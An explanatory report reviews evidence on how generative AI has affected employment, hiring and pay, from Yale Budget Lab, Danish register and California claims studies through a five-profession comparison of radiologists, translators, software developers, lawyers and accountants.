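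The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, publishes the best-known of these studies and updates it regularly. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* describes the first edition, which the Lab produced with Brookings in October 2025. The researchers found little sign that the share of workers in jobs with high, medium or low exposure had changed since ChatGPT's release, or that more of the unemployed came from exposed jobs. In its update of 14 October 2026, the Lab again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

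Large-scale displacement would also push many people into different work, so researchers track how fast the mix of occupations is changing. Brookings reports that over three years the mix changed about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996, and that the change did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. That is only mildly reassuring, because computers transformed office work over the following decades.

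SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* reports that the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting many people out of work, the rise should be clearly larger in the most exposed occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory also found no clear rise in unemployment among the workers with the highest observed exposure.

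Even among recent graduates, unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026, although many people expected it to. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared their unemployment rate with those of earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees, and found no significant relative increase. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result. This finding is consistent with the hiring gap in the payroll records, because graduates who cannot get programming jobs and work in shops instead still count as employed.

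Most executives report that AI has had no effect on staff numbers, and SIEPR notes that only 5% of firms in a Census Bureau survey report any effect, split evenly between gains and losses. SIEPR also cites a study by Ramp in which employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI, mainly at those that spent most on it per employee. But firms that are expanding can also afford to buy more AI, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

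In a review published by the Federal Reserve on 12 November 2026, its economists Carollo and colleagues call AI's effects on the labour market so far "small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come. They completed most of the analysis in June, and the conclusions are theirs, not the Federal Reserve's. In August, the research director of the New York Fed had also described the effects on labour and hiring as muted (Athreya (2026), in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*).

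### Chatbot users in the Danish registers

A weakness of all the comparisons by occupation is that they infer who uses AI from job titles. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked workers directly, then linked the answers to Danish government records of their monthly earnings and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary by RFBerlin, the research institute that published their 2026 paper, describes surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, marketing, IT support and teaching. The records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

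By then chatbots were common at work. Employers encouraged about 43% of the workers to use them, allowed another 21% to, and banned only 6% from doing so. Among workers whose employer took no position, 41% used chatbots, compared with 93% of those whose employer encouraged their use, supplied a company version and offered training.

Chatbot users earned more than other workers even before ChatGPT existed, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's earnings changed. They found no difference between users and similar non-users in the same occupation, and their confidence interval excludes an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. Hours did not change either. The result was the same for daily users, for people who saved more than an hour on the days they used a chatbot, and in each of the 11 occupations. Among users, 98% said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

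The content of their work did change. In workplaces that supported AI, about one user in five had taken on entirely new tasks. Some 42% of these tasks involved producing drafts, ideas or analysis, 35% checking what AI had produced (or, for teachers, spotting homework it had written), and 26% fitting AI into the organisation's routines (some tasks evidently belonged to more than one group). The new tasks are a small example of the work that can offset displacement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. When chatbots saved time, 85% of users spent it on other parts of the job, which helps explain why hours stayed the same.

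Users were also somewhat more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often in IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Too few users switched to affect the average, and ambitious people may be quicker both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

Danish employers, like American ones, have cut back on early-career jobs in exposed occupations. But the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, as it should have been if AI were doing the juniors' work. This is some of the best evidence against AI as the cause, because American payroll records don't identify which employers use it. It is not conclusive. Many people in the other workplaces also used chatbots, so the comparison is only between more use and less. Employers might also have stopped hiring juniors in anticipation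 of AI, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest for the US. And the Danish records end before AI agents that can finish long assignments alone came into wide use.

### What a finding of no effect rules out

When a study finds no effect distinguishable from zero (a null result), the effect may be tiny or the data may be too rough to reveal it. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) try to tell which is true of generative AI's effect on employment. They start from an extreme case, full conversion, in which employers turn every hour AI saves into a cut in employment.

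American workers reported that generative AI saved them 1.4% of their work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in mid-2026. If employers used all the time saved to employ fewer people, employment would be only about 2% lower than without AI. That would be around 3.5 million of the country's 160 million payroll jobs, but such a small percentage change would be hard to detect in a household survey.

Meng and Chen tested whether existing data exclude even this case by repeating the Budget Lab's type of comparison with the government's monthly household survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1.3% more in the more exposed occupations than in the comparison occupations, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0% less growth to 7.6% more. Because AI use is concentrated in exposed occupations, full conversion would have left them roughly 4.6% behind, which is just inside the interval,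 so the data do not exclude it.

Meng and Chen express this as two numbers, both of which measure job losses relative to the time people spend working with AI:

- **0.36** is the loss under full conversion. Workers save about 0.36 hours for each hour they use AI. An occupation that does 10% of its work with AI would therefore lose about 3.6% of its jobs.
- **0.39** is the largest loss that the employment data allow. The same occupation could have lost up to about 3.9% of its jobs without the survey showing it clearly.

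Because 0.39 is larger than 0.36, the data can't exclude the possibility that every saved hour became a lost job. Other versions of the comparison give the same answer:

| Comparison | Largest loss the data allow | Loss under full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab's design | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Budget Lab's design, with the 2015–2019 trend removed | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| An earlier design by Bharat Chandar of Stanford, to early 2025 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

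This is not evidence that full conversion happened. The best single estimate is that exposed occupations grew slightly faster, and the Danish users mostly spent the time they saved on other tasks. The same interval also rules out some alarming possibilities, such as exposed occupations falling 10% behind.

The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is small, and Meng and Chen list many reasons to treat it cautiously. They chose which occupations to include after they knew the relevant results. They assume that every occupation responds to AI in the same way and that displaced workers don't move into the comparison occupations. Such moves would exaggerate the gap. An earlier run with 499 random draws seemed to exclude full conversion in the second row of the table, but a run with nearly two million did not.

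The most important assumption is that the time people spend using AI rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure score. If the rise were over 10% steeper, the data would rule out full conversion. In figures for 22 broad groups of occupations, the rise was only about a quarter as steep as assumed. If that is right, the employment data rule out even less than the table suggests. Those figures are too rough to settle the question, and Meng and Chen want trackers to publish hours of AI use for each occupation.

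Unemployment rates are even less sensitive to job losses. People without work usually find a job or stop looking within a few months, and some are never counted as unemployed. In Meng and Chen's model, if jobs had disappeared steadily since November 2022, about 2.8 people would be unemployed in a typical month for every 100 jobs lost so far. Massenkoff and McCrory's method can detect a rise in relative unemployment of about one percentage point. At the model's ratio, the most exposed quarter of workers would have to lose about 36% of their jobs to produce a rise that large (1 / 0.028 ≈ 36). The true threshold must be lower, since people would take much longer to find work after losses on that scale. But the near-identical rises of 0.77 and 0.85 points in SIEPR's figures are clearly consistent with a good deal of displacement.

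Using Danish data, Meng and Chen calculate that job losses among young workers at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use could equal at most about 35% of the time that chatbots saved, or 43% if encouragement raised use by less than they assume. That would mean that not all the time saved in Denmark up to 2024 turned into job losses, provided older workers lost no jobs and workers who used chatbots because of the encouragement saved as much time as other users.

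These tests should become more informative as people use AI more. If AI saved 4% of work hours instead of 2%, full conversion of those savings would leave exposed occupations about twice as far behind, and the gap would be much easier to detect with surveys of the same size.

### A shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs

Researchers who compare white-collar employment with its past trend reach a gloomier conclusion. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the US had 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have had if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers think employers never hired the missing workers, which matches the payroll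 evidence on young people.

Estimates like this depend heavily on the projected trend. The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is about 4.5% of the predicted total. It would have appeared by 2026 if white-collar employment had grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, for any reason. Slower population growth could cause this, as could a profession that had finished expanding. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

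They also report, without relying on a trend, that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. This is hard to dismiss, though it is measured from soon after the pandemic boom, when some employers had more staff than they needed.

The white-collar figures do not necessarily contradict the Budget Lab's, because they compare white-collar jobs with the rest of the economy, while the Budget Lab compares occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. AI barely affects some white-collar jobs, and some exposed occupations are not usually considered white-collar. The rest of the economy also includes health care, which has been hiring for reasons that have little to do with AI. White-collar employment could therefore fall without a gap appearing between more and less exposed occupations, in which case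 AI is a less likely cause of the fall.

The report also found that, in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, the share had hardly changed.

### Laid-off graduates in California

Most of the evidence so far concerns hiring, but there are some signs of layoffs too. When Californians claim unemployment benefit, they choose their previous occupation from a list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims by how exposed that occupation is to AI.

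California data show no surge in unemployment claims from the occupations most exposed to AI. These occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows their claims falling slightly in its latest figures, for October 2026, by 1.3% or 2.0% depending on the exposure measure.

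Graduates fared worse. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They then fell, but were still about 16,000 in May 2026, higher than before the pandemic. The increase among graduates from less exposed jobs was smaller and less regular. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than 50% and stayed high.

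AI is a poor explanation for the peak, which came eight months after ChatGPT's release and during a wave of technology layoffs. In the Bay Area, claims had begun to shift towards exposed occupations several months before the release, much as Frank and colleagues found in their study of unemployment risk. Hyman and colleagues accept that the early rise probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic, but find it harder to explain without AI why claims were still high in 2025 and 2026. The figures count claims and don't measure each worker's risk of making one, so claims may have stayed high partly because more graduates now work in these occupations than in 2019.

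Hyman and colleagues tested whether benefit claims could reveal AI layoffs by looking at six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs in 2024 and 2025. Claims from their staff jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially from people in jobs exposed to AI, and about 58% of those affected claimed within ten weeks. Claims data can therefore detect large layoffs of established employees. The data miss freelancers and most first-time jobseekers, which may be why they show no unusual rise among young claimants.

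### Why pay may be slow to react

If employers need fewer people to do a job, its pay should eventually fall relative to other jobs. But few employers cut the pay of existing staff, because cuts damage morale and the best people leave. They can instead give smaller rises and let inflation reduce the value of pay. With prices rising by 3% a year, freezing pay for three years cuts its value by about 8%. Hiring fewer people takes effect faster, which may be why the ADP records show a gap in young workers' employment but not in their base pay.

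Average pay can rise because of displacement. A firm with ten juniors on $60,000 and ten seniors on $120,000 pays an average of $90,000. If it stops replacing juniors who leave, and only five remain, the average rises to $100,000 without anyone getting a pay rise.

The fall in pay that Autor and Thompson's model predicts also takes time, because people newly able to do the job first have to notice, apply and get hired.

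Some economists look at what employers pay for particular kinds of knowledge rather than at average pay. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses American survey data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of education went with about 7.5% higher pay in the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, this premium fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the premium in the least exposed occupations. For a four-year degree, that is a fall from about 35% to 32%.

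An additional year of experience became worth 0.26 points more for people about three years into their careers and 0.12 points less for those at 25 years, with no clear change at 15 years. Levy Yeyati and colleagues offer a similar explanation to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, based on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge, but add that some of what older workers know concerns methods that AI has made obsolete. AI may therefore favour experience only up to a certain stage in a career.

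Gains and losses like these can cancel out, so this finding is compatible with the flat average earnings in Denmark. Selective hiring could also explain the finding. If employers in exposed occupations now hire only the strongest beginners, people with a few years' experience will look better paid even if employers value their experience no more than before.

Another 2026 working paper, by Absawy, uses the same survey and finds that the education premium rose. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think the difference may come from how the Census Bureau hides the exact pay of top earners. It used to record everyone above $2,884.61 a week as earning that amount. In April 2023 it began replacing that figure with the average for the top 3%, so recorded pay jumped even though actual pay had not changed. The rule affects 11.5% of workers in the exposed occupations and 0.7% in the unexposed ones, and it affects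 a larger share of highly educated workers than of others. Without a correction, the change could therefore make the premium appear to rise. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues applied the same cap to all years, their own estimate hardly moved.

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers analysed about five million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and scored each neighbourhood by how exposed its jobs were to AI. After ChatGPT's release, advertised wages fell by about 14% for each standard deviation of additional exposure, even though the more exposed neighbourhoods kept attracting highly educated workers. Workers with more education also gained less from being in exposed jobs. He, Zhao and colleagues think AI made skilled tasks easier, leaving more qualified people to compete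 for the difficult work that remained.

The timing makes a fall that large hard to attribute to AI. The estimated effect was 17.5% in 2023, but OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and Baidu opened its rival chatbot to the general public only at the end of that August. By 2024, when far more people had access to such tools, the effect had shrunk to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant. Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods had also been falling since 2021, when the Chinese government was tightening control of technology companies. The estimates account for that crackdown, the pandemic and the property slump, but all three hit the districts with the most exposed jobs.

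## Five professions compared

Averages across the whole workforce can hide the fact that one profession is losing work while another is short of staff. AI can do part of the work of radiologists, translators, software developers, lawyers and accountants, yet these professions have fared very differently. For each, it helps to ask which tasks AI now does in practice, whether clients buy more when the work gets cheaper, whether the law requires a person, and what has happened to jobs, entry-level hiring and pay.

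Official US figures cover most of this comparison, but the annual occupation survey combines three years of responses, so a sudden drop in 2026 would barely show yet.

### Radiologists and the advice of 2016

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes his less famous qualification, "It might be 10 years", but that period has now passed too.

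The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In March 2026 there were about 4,333 vacancies, and employers took an average of 130 days to fill one. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* gives the official projection of 5% more radiologists by 2034.

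The economist Joshua Gans, who co-wrote *O-Ring Automation* and was in the room when Hinton spoke in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about how well AI would read images from his advice. The advice follows from the prediction only under three conditions, none of which held: reading images is the whole job, faster reading doesn't lead to many more scans, and hospitals can use AI's reading without a doctor.

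*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes AI systems that flag abnormalities in images, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and sometimes draft a preliminary interpretation. The time saved varies a lot. A tool at the Mayo Clinic saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that software from his company, Rad AI, writes the conclusions of reports and saves close to an hour per shift. Chang used to read 150 to 200 studies a night, so an hour would be about 20 seconds per study.

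Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes operate on them. The health economist Christoph Herpfer argues that they spend more time on these tasks when AI speeds up reading scans, which is the "focus" mechanism in Gans and Goldfarb's model.

Demand for radiology also grew, with caseloads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made imaging cheaper and faster. But Americans also got older and more of them had health insurance, so nobody can say how much of the rise is due to AI. Price matters less for scans than in most markets, because a doctor orders the scan and an insurer usually pays for it. Jones (2026) writes in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. Technicians operate the scanners and don't interpret the results, so this shortage is evidence of demand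 for scans more than for radiologists.

Radiologists have unusually strong legal protection. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A 25% rise in scans therefore means 25% more final reads, which AI can shorten but not eliminate. It is also unclear who would be liable if AI missed a tumour and no doctor had looked at the scan.

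Hinton has since said that the forecast was only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI. The advice could have done real damage. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so a student put off in 2016 would otherwise have finished training at about the time the US was running short of radiologists. The doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

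Radiology's good decade doesn't guarantee another. Herpfer expects the job to survive until AI can do all of its tasks. In the O-ring model, that is also when automation starts to harm the worker. Wu's more immediate worry is that trainees who rely on AI too early may never learn to recognise its mistakes.

### Translators become proofreaders

Translators have lost the most. Many now do "post-editing", in which an agency has a machine translate the text and pays a freelancer to correct it. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a translator of Czech subtitles said one big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and cut this to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal and financial texts described cuts of about 50% in per-word rates. To earn the same per hour, the first translator would have to work 3.3 times as fast and the second about twice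 as fast. But careful post-editing may be no faster than translating, because the translator has to read the original and the machine's version side by side. One translator in Taiwan called it two or three times harder than translating.

This resembles what happened to the inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's study. AI took over the expert part of translation, working out how to convey a meaning in another language, and left a more routine part that more people can do. The Financial Times found that many experienced translators refuse post-editing and that less skilled people replace them. Autor and Thompson's model predicts lower pay but also more jobs. Those jobs haven't appeared, perhaps because a growing number of companies now use machine translations without paying anyone to correct them.

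The best study of the effect on employment is about Google Translate. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the US after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Translator employment did worse where more people adopted the app. This comparison could mislead if, for example, cities with many immigrants used the app more and also had unusual job markets. They therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the app but should affect translators' jobs only through that use. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

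Carl Benedikt Frey estimates that machine translation prevented the creation of about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of that period before ChatGPT's release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 78,300 translators and interpreters in 2023, according to the trade publication Slator, so by his estimate the profession was about a quarter smaller than it would have been without machine translation.

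The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* puts the official count at 73,900 jobs in 2025, 5.6% fewer than in 2023. Over the same period, the self-employed share fell from 32% to 28%, which works out at a fall from about 25,100 people to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. Allowing for rounding, almost the whole decline was among the self-employed, which fits the evidence from online marketplaces that freelancers lose work first.

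These totals probably understate the losses in written translation, because they include interpreters, who work with speech. CIOL, a British professional body for linguists, found that its interpreters were coping better than its translators. The Financial Times, which looked only at employees and over a longer period, found that translators' share of US employment had fallen almost 20% from its peak.

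High demand elasticity protects jobs only if the extra work still requires people. Cheaper translation has led people to translate far more, but mostly without a translator. Frey reports that the US translation industry's revenue grew by 10%, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period, so clients were spending less in real terms.

The law offers translators little protection. Most states require certification for court interpreters, but translators generally don't need a licence.

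Translators' median pay was $60,170 in May 2025, only 0.4% more than a year earlier, compared with a rise of 3.0% for all American workers. The Financial Times reports that translators' typical wages are now below the average for the whole economy, but in the Bureau's figures they are 18% above the median for all occupations. Both can be true because the average for all occupations is well above the median. Neither source includes freelancers' earnings.

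Some translators are still doing well. In a survey reported by The Brussels Times (*More than a third of translators see their turnover decline*), just over a third earned less in 2024 than in 2023, but just under a third earned more. One in three of those whose turnover fell blamed AI, or about one in nine of all respondents. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a splitting market, in which lower-value work is under threat but demand for linguists in more technical roles is healthy.

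*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) puts much of the blame on working arrangements. Agencies often introduce AI tools in a way that leaves translators only fixing the output, though translators can also use AI on their own terms. In the survey, 85% of respondents used tools like ChatGPT while translating, but about half refused to correct machine translations for clients.

### Software developers and the code they no longer type

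No official statistic measures how much code AI writes. The closest measure is Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure, which was 75% for computer programmers but measures tasks, not lines of code. The Financial Times reports that experienced developers now write little or no code by hand. They spend more time coordinating people and AI agents and deciding what to build.

Employment has nevertheless kept growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* counts 1,717,800 developers in 2025, about 24,000 more than in 2024. Their median pay rose by 2.2% to $135,980, less than the rise for all workers.

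Job titles are part of the explanation. The Bureau treats computer programmers, who mainly write and test code, as a separate occupation with median pay of $100,390. It says developers work out what users need and design the software, and that writing code is not their main responsibility. By that definition, AI could write nearly all the code and still leave developers with most of their job. In practice the titles overlap a great deal, and many people employed as developers used to spend their days writing code.

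The Bureau has lowered its growth projection for software developers. It previously projected that their number would grow by 15.8% to 1,961,400 in 2034, according to the careers page *Software Developers*. It now projects 10% growth to 1,892,600 in 2035, which is 68,800 fewer developers than it had projected for 2034. The new rate is still more than three times the rate for all occupations, and the Bureau cites demand for AI products, robotics, connected devices and security.

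Software is the field where customers would most plausibly buy much more if the price fell, since most companies have a list of programs they would like but can't afford. There is little direct evidence of this. The studies of freelance marketplaces suggest that clients switched to different kinds of software work, but it isn't clear that they bought more in total.

It is also hard to tell from total employment how beginners are faring, and studies of junior jobs and vacancies differ on whether firms that adopt AI hire more or fewer of them. Developers have no licence to protect them, though an employer may choose to have a person approve code that runs a bank's payments.

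### Lawyers and the value of a signature

AI now does legal research, reviews contracts and writes first drafts. In a trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, even an outdated model made law students clearly more productive on some assignments.

The legal job market shows no sign of damage so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers* reports 864,800 jobs in 2024, with median pay of $151,160, and projects 4% growth by 2034. *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* (Mehta, 2026) covers the whole legal services industry, including paralegals and secretaries. The industry employed about 1.237 million people in April 2026, close to a record and 20,800 more than a year earlier. LawFuel's *How Many Lawyers Are in the US?* counts 1,374,720 active lawyers in 2025, up 1.4% after five years of almost no growth. This count is higher than the Bureau's, probably because many people keep their licence while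 doing another job.

New lawyers were doing well too. Among 2024 law graduates, 93.4% had jobs within ten months, the highest rate on record. But large American firms usually choose recruits about two years before they start, so they made many of these hiring decisions in 2022 or 2023. The graduates of 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of AI's effect on hiring.

American law generally allows only licensed lawyers to represent other people in court, and clients can sue a lawyer for negligent work. This protects fewer jobs than the rule on radiology. A doctor has to read every scan, but a court needs only one partner's signature on a brief, whether five associates or an AI drafted it. A careful partner will want someone to check the citations, which keeps some work for associates. Liability therefore protects the people who take responsibility for the work much better than the people who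 prepare it, most of whom are juniors.

The way lawyers charge affects who gains from faster work. Suppose a contract review takes 100 hours at $500 an hour, and AI cuts it to 60 hours:

| How the firm charges | Client pays before AI | Client pays with AI | Extra reviews needed to keep the same staff busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour | $50,000 | $30,000 | 67% |
| Fixed fee | $50,000 | $50,000 | 67% |

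A firm that bills by the hour loses $20,000 per review if it uses AI, so it has a reason to avoid AI or raise its rates. If it uses AI anyway, the client saves 40% and may order more reviews. A firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the saving, so it has a strong reason to use AI, but its clients have no new reason to order more reviews. Fixed fees are therefore better for the firm's owners and probably worse for its associates, unless competition pushes the fee down.

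There is little evidence on how much more legal work clients would buy if it were cheaper. Many people go without a lawyer because they can't afford one, and some would presumably pay for cheap advice. But a company that buys one rival a year needs only one set of merger documents, whatever they cost.

### Accountants and the graduate intake

Accounting firms have been more open about their plans for juniors, though not consistent. The Big Four (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) audit most large companies, also sell consulting, and train many graduates.

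In September 2025, PwC's British firm planned to take 200 fewer entry-level recruits and cited AI (Mousicos, 2025, *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*). A year later, its intake was about 1,300, "broadly consistent" with the year before, so hiring had stopped falling but had not recovered (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). The firm's chief executive, Marco Amitrano, now rejected the idea that AI would reduce the number of young people it hires, blamed economic instability and low investment, and expected recruitment across the sector to "push back up".

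In August 2026, PwC's American chief executive, Paul Griggs, said his firm was recruiting fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists, according to Stan (2026) in *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*. This is compatible with Amitrano's statement, even apart from the difference in country, because Amitrano was counting all young recruits and Griggs was describing which jobs they get. A steady intake of 1,300 could include fewer trainee auditors every year. Both firms advise clients on AI, so neither executive is neutral.

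Other signs suggest pressure on staff numbers and pay, though not all of them are linked to AI. KPMG and Deloitte offered British staff redundancy payments above the legal minimum to reduce their headcount, according to Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Revealed*. Clients of the Big Four and the consulting company Accenture are demanding a share of the savings from AI, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026). In Norway, the Big Four pay new recruits between 580,000 and 600,000 kroner a year. Colliander (2026), in *AI sätter stopp för lönefesten på Big 4*, writes that these salaries are barely keeping pace with the rest of the labour market as AI takes over junior tasks. The firms are also redesigning their graduate programmes around AI, according to Ward-Brennan (2026), in *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*.

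The Big Four employ only a small part of the profession. The US had 1,449,800 accountants and auditors in 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* (2022), and 1,579,800 in 2024, a rise of 9%. In the later edition, the Bureau projects growth of another 5% by 2034. It expects AI to automate routine work such as data entry and leave accountants more time for analysis and advice, without reducing overall demand for them.

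Median pay rose only 8%, from $77,250 in 2021 to $83,680 in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. Consumer prices rose by about 19% over the same period. Inflation peaked before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't be the main reason pay fell behind prices.

The outlook is worse for the clerks who work alongside accountants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* projects that their employment will fall by 6%, or 85,600 jobs, between 2025 and 2035. Clerks do more of the routine recording that software handles well, and they need neither a degree nor a licence.

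Accountants have some legal protection, because only a certified public accountant may sign the reports that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. But as in law, one signature can cover the work of a large team. The law also creates demand, because companies have to file accounts whatever the price. That keeps accountants in work during a recession, but it also means that halving the price of an audit wouldn't double the number of audits. A small business might, however, buy much more advice at a lower price. The German tax advisers in Brüll and colleagues' experiment likewise expected automation to increase their revenue, not to shrink their staff.

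### What separates translators from the rest

| | Radiologists | Translators and interpreters | Software developers | Lawyers | Accountants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What AI does** | Flags and measures findings, drafts parts of reports | Often the whole translation | Much of the code | Research, contract review, first drafts | Data entry and other routine work |
| **Do clients buy more if it is cheaper?** | Scans are up, partly because of AI | Yes, but mostly from machines | Probably | Unknown | Perhaps advice, but not audits |
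| **Does the law require a person?** | Yes, for every scan under public insurance | Only in most state courts | No | Yes, but one can sign for many | Yes, for listed companies' filings |
| **Jobs** | +10% in ten years | −5.6%, 2023–25 | +1.4%, 2024–25 | +1.7% in legal services, year to April 2026 | +9%, 2021–24 |
| **Entry level** | Shortage of radiologists | Less skilled people doing post-editing | Studies disagree | Record employment for class of 2024 | Flat at PwC UK, fewer juniors at PwC US |
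| **Pay** | +9% in 2025 | +0.4%, 2024–25 | +2.2%, 2024–25 | $151,160 in 2024 | +2.4%, 2024–25 |

Jobs, hiring and pay are outcomes, so the explanation for them has to come from the first three rows. Legal protection fits the results for radiologists, who have the most, and translators, who have almost none, but not for software developers, who have none and whose numbers are still growing. Licensing also didn't stop PwC's American firm from hiring fewer junior accountants. Demand could explain more, but there is too little evidence to fill in that cell for lawyers.

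The five professions differ most in how much of the job AI takes over. A client can often use a machine translation as it is. In the other professions, a person still has to combine AI's output with other work, such as using a scan reading in a consultation or fitting code to what a customer wants. The same distinction applies within professions. Bookkeeping clerks and junior consultants do more of the self-contained work than accountants and partners, and employers expect to need fewer clerks and junior consultants.

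However, translators are the only one of the five professions that has clearly lost out, so anything peculiar to them would explain the result equally well. About 28% of translators are self-employed, compared with 5% of accountants, and agencies often decide how translators use AI. Translators have also faced usable machine translation for much longer than the other professions have faced usable AI.

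That head start may matter most. The number of American translators almost stopped growing around 2010 but fell markedly only in the last five years, according to the Financial Times. As late as 2018, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that translator jobs would grow 18%, to 80,300 by 2026, according to Slator, but there were 73,900 in 2025. Developers and accountants, with rising employment and favourable projections, look much as translators did in 2018.
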